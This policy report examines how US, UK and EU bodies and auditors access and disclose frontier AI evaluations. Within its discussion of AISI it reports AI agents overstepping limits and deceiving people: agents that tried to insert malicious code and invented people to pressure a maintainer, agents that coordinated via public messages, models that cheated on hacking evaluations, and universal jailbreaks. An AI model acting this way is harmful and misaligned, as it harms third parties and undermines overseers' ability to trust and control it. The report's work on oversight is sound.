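The senators asked what standards and legal authority apply to restricting a model, which officials are responsible, and what procedure a company can follow if it disagrees. They asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked what authority the government relies on when it tells a developer to change a model, and how officials record those changes. An answer might explain the "many changes" that Sam Altman said OpenAI made to GPT-5.6.

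The letter went to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, and the directors of ONCD and OSTP, but not to the NSA or Homeland Security. The six recipients could have passed questions on, but might have answered only for their own offices.

AI companies seem to have known more about the framework than most of Congress did. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, Politico reported that the White House had accepted a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made in joint comments on the draft, that developers remain free to run A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) without government interference. Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, may have had classified briefings, but the five senators were still asking for basic facts after the companies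 had helped edit the text.

Officials didn't publish the framework, whatever they told the senators. The 30 days ran out in early September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president on 9 September to release the text.

In March, Warner had also written to developers to ask which models they had supplied to the Defense Department, on which computer systems and at which classification levels (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). A company can decline to answer such a letter, and it may need the Pentagon's permission to discuss classified work.

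None of these letters was a subpoena, and the Democrats who signed the August letter were in the minority. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, after winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. The new majorities could subpoena answers to the nine questions without passing a law.

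Congress has an earlier opportunity on 17 December, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The hearing follows a scandal over shipments of Nvidia chips to China, but members could also ask Lutnick about the June directive on Anthropic's models, because the committee oversees export controls.

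### Bills that would require reports and audits

Congress is considering four main proposals on frontier models. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Status | Who would examine developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft released 4 June, then split into 11 bills; none had reached the House floor by mid-September | Private auditors licensed by CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July; its Democratic co-author later revised it | Private auditors, with licensed ones for the largest developers |
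| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |

The Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, auditors would get access to company material and report to CAISI. Developers could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity would probably attract more firms to auditing, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

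The same draft would require three GAO reports: one on regulations that hold back AI, one on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software, and one on liquid cooling for data centres. None would cover how the government reviews models or chooses trusted partners.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved its share of the package in July. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan.

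The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has the most detailed audit rules available for comparison. It would require annual audits of developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get unredacted records, though the company could require the auditor to read them on site and could restrict note-taking. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months. That organisation would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first.

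It isn't clear how much of the annual audit report the Commerce Department would see. One clause requires the developer to send the department a redacted report. Another requires a developer who redacts a publication to give the department the complete version. The second clause seems to cover audit reports too, but a company could argue that the first applies because it is more specific. Congress could clarify which clause applies by adding a sentence.

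The July text would also let a developer delay its public report on a new model if it released the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons. The developer would have to give the report to the Commerce Department in the meantime. This provision would fit a release to trusted partners like the one for Mythos. But if the model never went beyond those partners, the public might never get the report.

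Under the July text, the department would send Congress an annual report on serious safety incidents starting in 2028, with details combined and anonymised and any national security information left out. The clause doesn't provide for a classified annex. State attorneys general could choose to receive the individual incident reports. Congressional committees could still request or subpoena those reports, but the annual report alone would give even the intelligence committees less detail than a participating attorney general would receive.

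A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give Congress more information. According to De Mooy, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would have to assess the risk of criminals using its model for a cyberattack, but apparently not the risk from a lawful military operation using the same model. Congress would have to rely on its existing powers to examine the military use.

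Trahan's revised version would keep stronger state laws in force. She published a summary on 19 November but still hadn't published the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the current bills with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy first released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues explain, government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and the commerce secretary could block a dangerous model.

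The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the inputs used to develop them. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI would presumably need job logs and chip counts to enforce a limit on it. No other proposal comes as close to requiring companies to show the government how they allocate compute. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

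Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in controlling releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize the administration's current approach. A licensing system would at least produce an official decision for each model, with an applicant, a date and a result. GAO and the committees could request those decisions, but for now they may find only an email or a note of a phone call.

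All four proposals lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier model rules, but says the scope and timing of any laws are uncertain because President Trump can veto them.

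## What can auditors of private developers see?

No federal law yet requires an AI developer to give an independent auditor access to its files, so the auditor sees what the developer agrees to show. Their agreement usually also controls what the auditor may tell others. This will partly change in 2028, when Illinois starts to require annual audits of the largest developers.

Trade secret law is one reason for these confidentiality agreements. A developer that shows outsiders its training methods without a promise of confidentiality could lose trade secret protection for them. Its contracts with cloud companies, customers and government agencies may also forbid it to share some records. As a result, the public often gets an auditor's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

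### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What the auditor still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | What the model could do without them; anything unreleased |
| Model with safeguards off | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether the company sells the same model; whether its own tests were honest |
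| Internal documents | Whether published results match the records, and whether managers followed their own rules | Whether the file is complete |
| Staff interviews | How people really made a decision | Whether they are candid |
| Compute logs | What the chips were doing, including training runs that nobody announced | Whether the logs cover every chip |

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels". A level 1 audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, but gets only a limited set of documents.

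A level 2 audit takes months at least and covers much more of the company. The auditor gets compute allocation records, samples of training and testing logs, decision records and interviews with staff from several departments. With this access, the auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests. The auditor can also compare statistical patterns in the audited model's answers with those of the model the company sells, to check whether they are the same.

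Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at levels 1 and 2 are better at catching mistakes than fraud. At level 3, the lead auditor would stay for years, with full access to the models' internals and the authority to examine anything. Level 4 auditors could detect a company actively trying to deceive them. In January 2026 they judged neither level 3 nor level 4 feasible yet. They recommended level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

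A basic audit would therefore leave out compute allocation. This is a serious omission because an auditor could test a company's best-known model thoroughly and never hear about a more capable one that only its staff use. Suppose a company logged 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the projects it has described used 80 million. The other 20 million might have gone to failed experiments or an undisclosed training run, but the auditor would at least know to ask about them. If the company couldn't explain the difference, that would be worth reporting even if the cause was only bad record-keeping.

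Audit findings also go out of date quickly. A developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter the week after an audit, and the old result may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

### Who pays, who edits and who publishes

Outsiders rarely see the contracts between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

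Even a developer that pays no fee usually controls something the evaluator needs. METR, for example, discloses on its website that AI companies have given it free use of their models. An evaluator that relied on such help might hesitate to offend the company. Paid auditors have a stronger conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position because there are so few frontier developers.

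A company can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. But a right to remove anything non-public, like the one OpenAI had over the Hugging Face report, could cover almost every interesting finding. If a company insists on that right, the auditor should at least be free to say which conclusions depend on the missing evidence, as METR was in October, so that readers know which ones they are taking on trust.

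Before the work starts, the contract should also commit the auditor to publishing the main conclusions, whatever they are. Otherwise a company could commission three reviews and release only the most favorable. A company could also avoid review altogether. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

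### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. To review a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first level 1 audits. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered Anthropic's redactions.

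In May, METR (2026) published a much more critical review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

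METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) used non-public material that Anthropic provided for it. It also used evidence from METR's previous review: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public copy, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR wrote that if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field supported it. A summary that said only that METR agreed would therefore be true but very misleading.

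METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is a good practice that other auditors could easily copy. If a company fixes its report after an auditor complains and only the final version comes out, readers can't tell how bad the first one was.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

Three states have passed very similar laws on frontier developers. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act this year through a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that the governor signed on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois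 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the independent audit as the law's most notable addition.

The main duties in all three laws fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish their framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

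When one of these companies releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The laws don't list the details that make a result meaningful, such as the number of attempts or the tools the model had. A company could probably comply without publishing most of what an auditor would need to interpret the 40% hacking score in the earlier example.

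The laws count letting any third party use a model as deployment, so a release to trusted partners qualifies. A developer that gave a model to twenty companies for defensive work would seem to have to publish a report at that point. It wouldn't have to publish one for lending the model to an evaluator.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, so a researcher who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing result cannot directly challenge the redaction under these laws.

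| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Exempt from public records law | Reports of safety incidents, internal-use risk assessments and employees' warnings | Reports of safety incidents and internal-use risk assessments | California's three categories, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
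| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter for the federal review of frontier models, because a company whose agreement with the government forbade it to disclose a test result could argue that the contract overrides its duty to publish. New York's act has no such clause, though a developer there could still redact the result on national security grounds.

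California and New York both considered stronger rules. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, leaving time for the auditing industry to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The first version of the RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The rewritten act contains neither rule. Losing the record-keeping rule is worse for auditors, because nobody can repeat an old test if the company has thrown away the settings.

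### What the Illinois audit covers

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes only the most obvious pressure on the auditor, because the developer could still choose a friendlier one the following year.

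The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers added protections for proprietary information and clearer rules on the audit's contents after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

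The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't judge whether the company's models are safe, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. But the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should be able to compare a published safety claim with the test records.

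Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. The act lets the company redact the report even if those officials ask for access to it, so they might see no more than the public does. The act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently thought the officials might sometimes get one, perhaps through an investigation. Giving them the full report from the start would be much simpler.

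### Could a state audit reach compute allocation?

None of the three laws requires a developer to reveal how it divides its compute. They use compute mainly to define frontier models, by adding up the operations used in the original training run and in any later changes to the model.

An Illinois auditor could still have to read job logs. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a company's framework said that safety research would get 20% of its chips, the auditor would need compute records to check. A false claim about that share might also break the ban on misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But companies can easily avoid this scrutiny by leaving numbers out of their frameworks, and OpenAI's experience with its 20% pledge gives them a reason to do so.

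New York can act more directly, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation if they would help safety and transparency. The office could require companies to report quarterly totals of chip-hours spent on training, safety research, internal use and serving customers. Companies might argue in court that this went beyond the act.

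### Models that only the developer uses

A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before any customer sees it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During that time the model could be writing code, running experiments or helping to train its successor.

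The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and a company that carried out few assessments would have little to report. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage these risks, but the laws set no minimum standard for the assessments.

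Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard report that companies could use in California, New York and the European Union. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. To keep the work manageable, most of the report could focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Indicators of threats from the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators, since publishing them could show an insider which controls were weak.

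Another 2026 proposal, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, covers an internal model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards, and who oversees it. It weighs the risks and benefits of disclosing each kind of information, and suggests that some could go in public system cards and some in private reports to regulators. The amount of compute a company uses internally would fit well in these private reports, because it would help show whether a few researchers were trying out a model or thousands of copies were doing the company's research.

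Both proposals depend on the developer to describe its own activities accurately. An auditor with access to job logs could check the reported dates and scale of use.

### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most audits, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that giving one institution too much control over AI oversight would be risky. But they think a purely private system could become a formality.

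They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audited.

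Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. This conflict is less worrying because their proposals for supervision would also constrain those organisations. The harder problem is that auditors need a precise standard. An accountant can check a company's profits against detailed accounting rules, but an AI auditor may have only the company's own framework and best practice that changes every few months.

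### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that no auditor thought to ask about. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited the letter when considering an earlier AI safety bill.

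SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

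SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster might be the first to notice that safety research was getting far less compute than the company claimed, but probably wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer if they reported a legal violation, such as a misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits. Reporting a broken promise that violated no law would be riskier.

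Whistleblower protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The text that the Illinois General Assembly considered adds the state's emergency management agency. Neither list includes journalists or outside auditors. New York's AI act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law. An outside auditor who discovers a hidden danger isn't the developer's employee and may be bound by a nondisclosure agreement, so the audit contract should name the officials the auditor can warn.

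A state can't authorise anyone to disclose classified information. An employee who learns that their company exaggerated the results of its own unclassified safety test can take the evidence to California's attorney general. But if the employee learns, through work on an NSA contract, that a classified benchmark score contradicts the company's public claims, giving the score to the attorney general or a newspaper could be a crime. Courts have generally not accepted good motives as a defence.

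That employee can still report the problem to someone cleared to receive it. Federal law lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law also protects these employees from reprisals for reporting. The committees could then ask for the benchmark results, though the public might never learn of the report.

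## How do Britain and the European Union handle the same problem?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and publishes many of its findings, but it can't compel a developer to hand over a model. The European Union's regulator has legal powers over developers and must keep what it learns confidential. In both places, the officials who hold an evaluation normally decide whether the public sees it.

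### What AISI publishes

The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. But in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish only a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

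By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models and had shared the results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report published a selection of combined results. Testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort in "Model B" as in a model released six months earlier by the same company or another one. AISI didn't name either model, so a laboratory choosing between them couldn't use the result, and other researchers couldn't repeat the comparison.

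The AI Security Institute (AISI) published much more about named models in 2026. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a September finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered more often than earlier OpenAI models with software that other people would install. AISI released its Mythos results six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, disclosing a weakness in its own tests that it could easily have kept quiet.

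That month AISI and CAISI also published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The White House had halted CAISI's reports in June, but Americans could still read these findings on a British website. This conclusion suited Washington, though, so it doesn't show that CAISI could have published an embarrassing result the same way.

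Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares more with developers than with the public. It tells developers about the flaws it finds so they can fix them, and in return it gets unusual access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI also works with national security agencies to prepare for new threats. As with CAISI, outsiders can't tell whether the published results are typical.

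### AISI's report on its own failure

AISI's most detailed disclosure is about a hacking exercise that went wrong in July 2026. Some of the AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

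The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) names the models and describes the institute's own mistakes. Staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits.

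AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. The published figures let readers work out a rate for each of the two models involved:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

The totals alone make Mythos look about seven times as likely to misbehave, which could easily lead a reader to too strong a conclusion about the difference between the models. AISI also disclosed that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

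AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two were still settling its scope when AISI published. The scope matters because a review of this one exercise wouldn't show whether agents had done similar things unnoticed in earlier tests, which AISI was checking itself.

### Which models AISI gets to test

Ministers are less open about AISI's access to models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

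Officials were more forthcoming in September. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The statement didn't address whether Anthropic had withheld a model. But because officials were willing to discuss a particular test, it is harder to argue that revealing whether a test took place is too sensitive.

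The US government can also affect what AISI tests. In October Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described this as the reversal of a White House ban on British access to the newest models from American companies, including OpenAI. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra in September, unless it began afterwards. Publishing the dates when AISI gained and lost access to each model would settle the question and give attackers very little help.

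In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In its report *Guardrails for Growth*, a House of Commons committee later recommended a similar regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply the technical evidence.

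Developers share sensitive details with AISI partly because it helps them fix their models and can't punish them, so they might share less if its findings went straight to a regulator. The drawback of separating the two jobs is that a developer can avoid a bad result by refusing the test, and then there is no evaluation for anyone to request.

### Requesting an evaluation under British law

Britain passed its own Freedom of Information Act in 2000. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, so a request for its records would now probably go there. Two exemptions are especially likely to apply.

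Section 23 covers information that relates to the security and intelligence bodies named in the Act, or that a public authority received from them directly or indirectly. The National Archives relied on it to refuse part of a request about intelligence records. The exemption is absolute, so a requester can't defeat it by showing that disclosure would benefit the public. If an intelligence agency designed part of a hacking test for AISI, section 23 could protect that part even if publishing it would do no harm.

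Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". Courts interpret "required" as reasonably necessary, and officials don't have to prove that disclosure would cause damage. Unlike section 23, section 24 also requires that the public interest in secrecy outweigh the public interest in disclosure. A minister can sign a certificate to support a claim under either section, and a requester can appeal against the certificate to a tribunal.

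Requesters normally complain first to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. A complaint can lead to disclosure even if the Commissioner doesn't uphold it. AISI's former parent department cited section 24 to refuse two parts of a request about the 2024 general election, but released the information sought in one part during the Commissioner's investigation, according to ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The Commissioner didn't uphold the complaint.

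The next step is an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), Williams had asked the Home Office for every report by its Extremism Analysis Unit, along with a list of the titles. The judges let the Home Office withhold the reports and all of the 216 titles except 26 that it had already released in 2019. They accepted that a complete, dated list would show extremists which subjects the unit had studied and which it had neglected. The same reasoning could easily apply to AI tests.

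The government could make the same argument about a list of AISI's evaluations, because the list might show which dangers AISI had never tested for. AISI's openness about some tests might not help a requester. When Williams pointed out that nobody had shown any harm from the 2019 release, the tribunal replied that a partial list is very different from a full one.

Someone requesting this information from AISI would have good answers to this argument. AISI publicly names the broad areas it tests, such as biology and hacking, so a list of model names and test dates would reveal less than the detailed titles in the Williams case. The requester could also ask only for the number of evaluations and the proportion AISI had published. Later tribunals don't have to follow a First-tier ruling, but this one applied principles from higher courts, which expect judges to think very carefully before overriding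 officials' sincere views on national security.

The case took nearly 22 months from Williams's first request to the ruling, long enough for an AI evaluation to go out of date.

### Closed hearings

The tribunal saw much more than Williams did. It read all 216 titles and a sample of ten reports, then questioned a Home Office official, Anuj Mathew, without Williams present. The judges asked some questions on Williams's behalf. Afterwards they read out a summary that the Home Office had agreed to.

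Williams learned from the summary that Mathew had explained why old reports were still sensitive "with reference to specific report titles". He didn't learn which titles, so he couldn't dispute the examples. Similarly, someone requesting the results of an AI test might know that the developer had repaired a flaw months earlier, but wouldn't learn which flaw the official considered dangerous.

Some British cases use a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the hearing. Special advocates are central to closed material procedures, in which a civil court considers evidence that one side can't see. Like cleared lawyers in American cases, the advocate normally can't discuss the secret evidence with the excluded person.

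The British judge can use the secret evidence, unlike an American judge faced with the state secrets privilege. That may save a claim that an American court would dismiss, but it also means someone can lose because of evidence they have never seen.

### Parliament and the public auditors

Parliament doesn't depend on freedom of information requests, but its committees have had trouble getting access to AISI. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In September its chair complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

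Another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. She asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She said she intended to publish the reply. Her questions could help establish what the government knew, but a minister can answer them without giving the committee any test results.

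The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, is better suited to checking whether AISI follows its own procedures, for example by comparing the number of tests with the number of published reports. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but it oversees the intelligence agencies, and AISI isn't one. The committee might therefore find it easier to examine an agency's copy of an evaluation than AISI's own file.

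The prime minister can make a document public much faster than any of these bodies can. On 29 November AISI wrote to Andy Burnham about the risks of using AI to build more capable AI. The next day Burnham read passages to a committee of senior MPs, including a warning that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he had also asked AISI to publish the letter, which appeared that afternoon. MPs could then read AISI's conclusions and its admission that it was highly uncertain, but they still couldn't check any unpublished tests behind those conclusions.

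### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to demand documents from developers and to evaluate general-purpose models. A developer that ignored a valid demand would be defying a regulator, whereas in Britain a developer can decline a test without breaking the law.

The same law restricts what the public learns, because Article 78 requires those who handle the information to keep it confidential. The AI Office could therefore learn more about a model than AISI does but publish less. Developers have good reason to want this protection, since they have less room to negotiate over a legal demand than over a voluntary test.

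Article 2(3) excludes military and national security uses from the Act. Suppose a company sells a model to banks and adapts a separate version solely for an army. The AI Office could examine the commercial model, but it couldn't use the Act to demand the army's test results for the adapted version. By contrast, Britain's AISI tests models partly for national security reasons, but has no power to make companies provide them.

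People can request EU documents under Regulation 1049/2001. If the Commission refuses, they can ask the EU courts to overturn the refusal or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can only recommend a different decision. Someone seeking an AI evaluation would probably do best to ask for information that reveals little about a company's technology, such as the date of the test, the model version and the general conclusion.

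The European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, covers both AI and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme. Its auditors are well placed to ask who used a publicly funded machine and whether that use matched the programme's aims. They would have much less reason to examine how a private developer allocates its own chips.

### Who can read a withheld evaluation, and who can order its release?

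The table covers evaluations that a government body holds. Access depends on the reader's legal role and the exemptions that apply.

| | Who outside the executive may read it | Who outside the executive may order its release |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Information Commissioner and tribunal judges; a special advocate in some closed hearings; public auditors and the Intelligence and Security Committee within their remits | The Commissioner or a tribunal, but not if section 23 applies |
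| European Union | EU judges and the Ombudsman when they review a refusal; the Court of Auditors if an audit requires it | The EU courts, by overturning a refusal |
| United States | Federal judges; cleared GAO auditors; congressional committees | A federal judge in a freedom of information case, if no exemption applies |

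## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

Judges, auditors and regulators check secret records by reading them. Some newer technical methods could make part of that reading unnecessary. With these methods, a developer could keep its job logs, model and test results private and still give outsiders good evidence for one narrow claim, such as "we ran no training job above this size". Several already work on small problems, but most published demonstrations cover single chips, small models or simulated data centres.

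### Fixing a record so that later changes show

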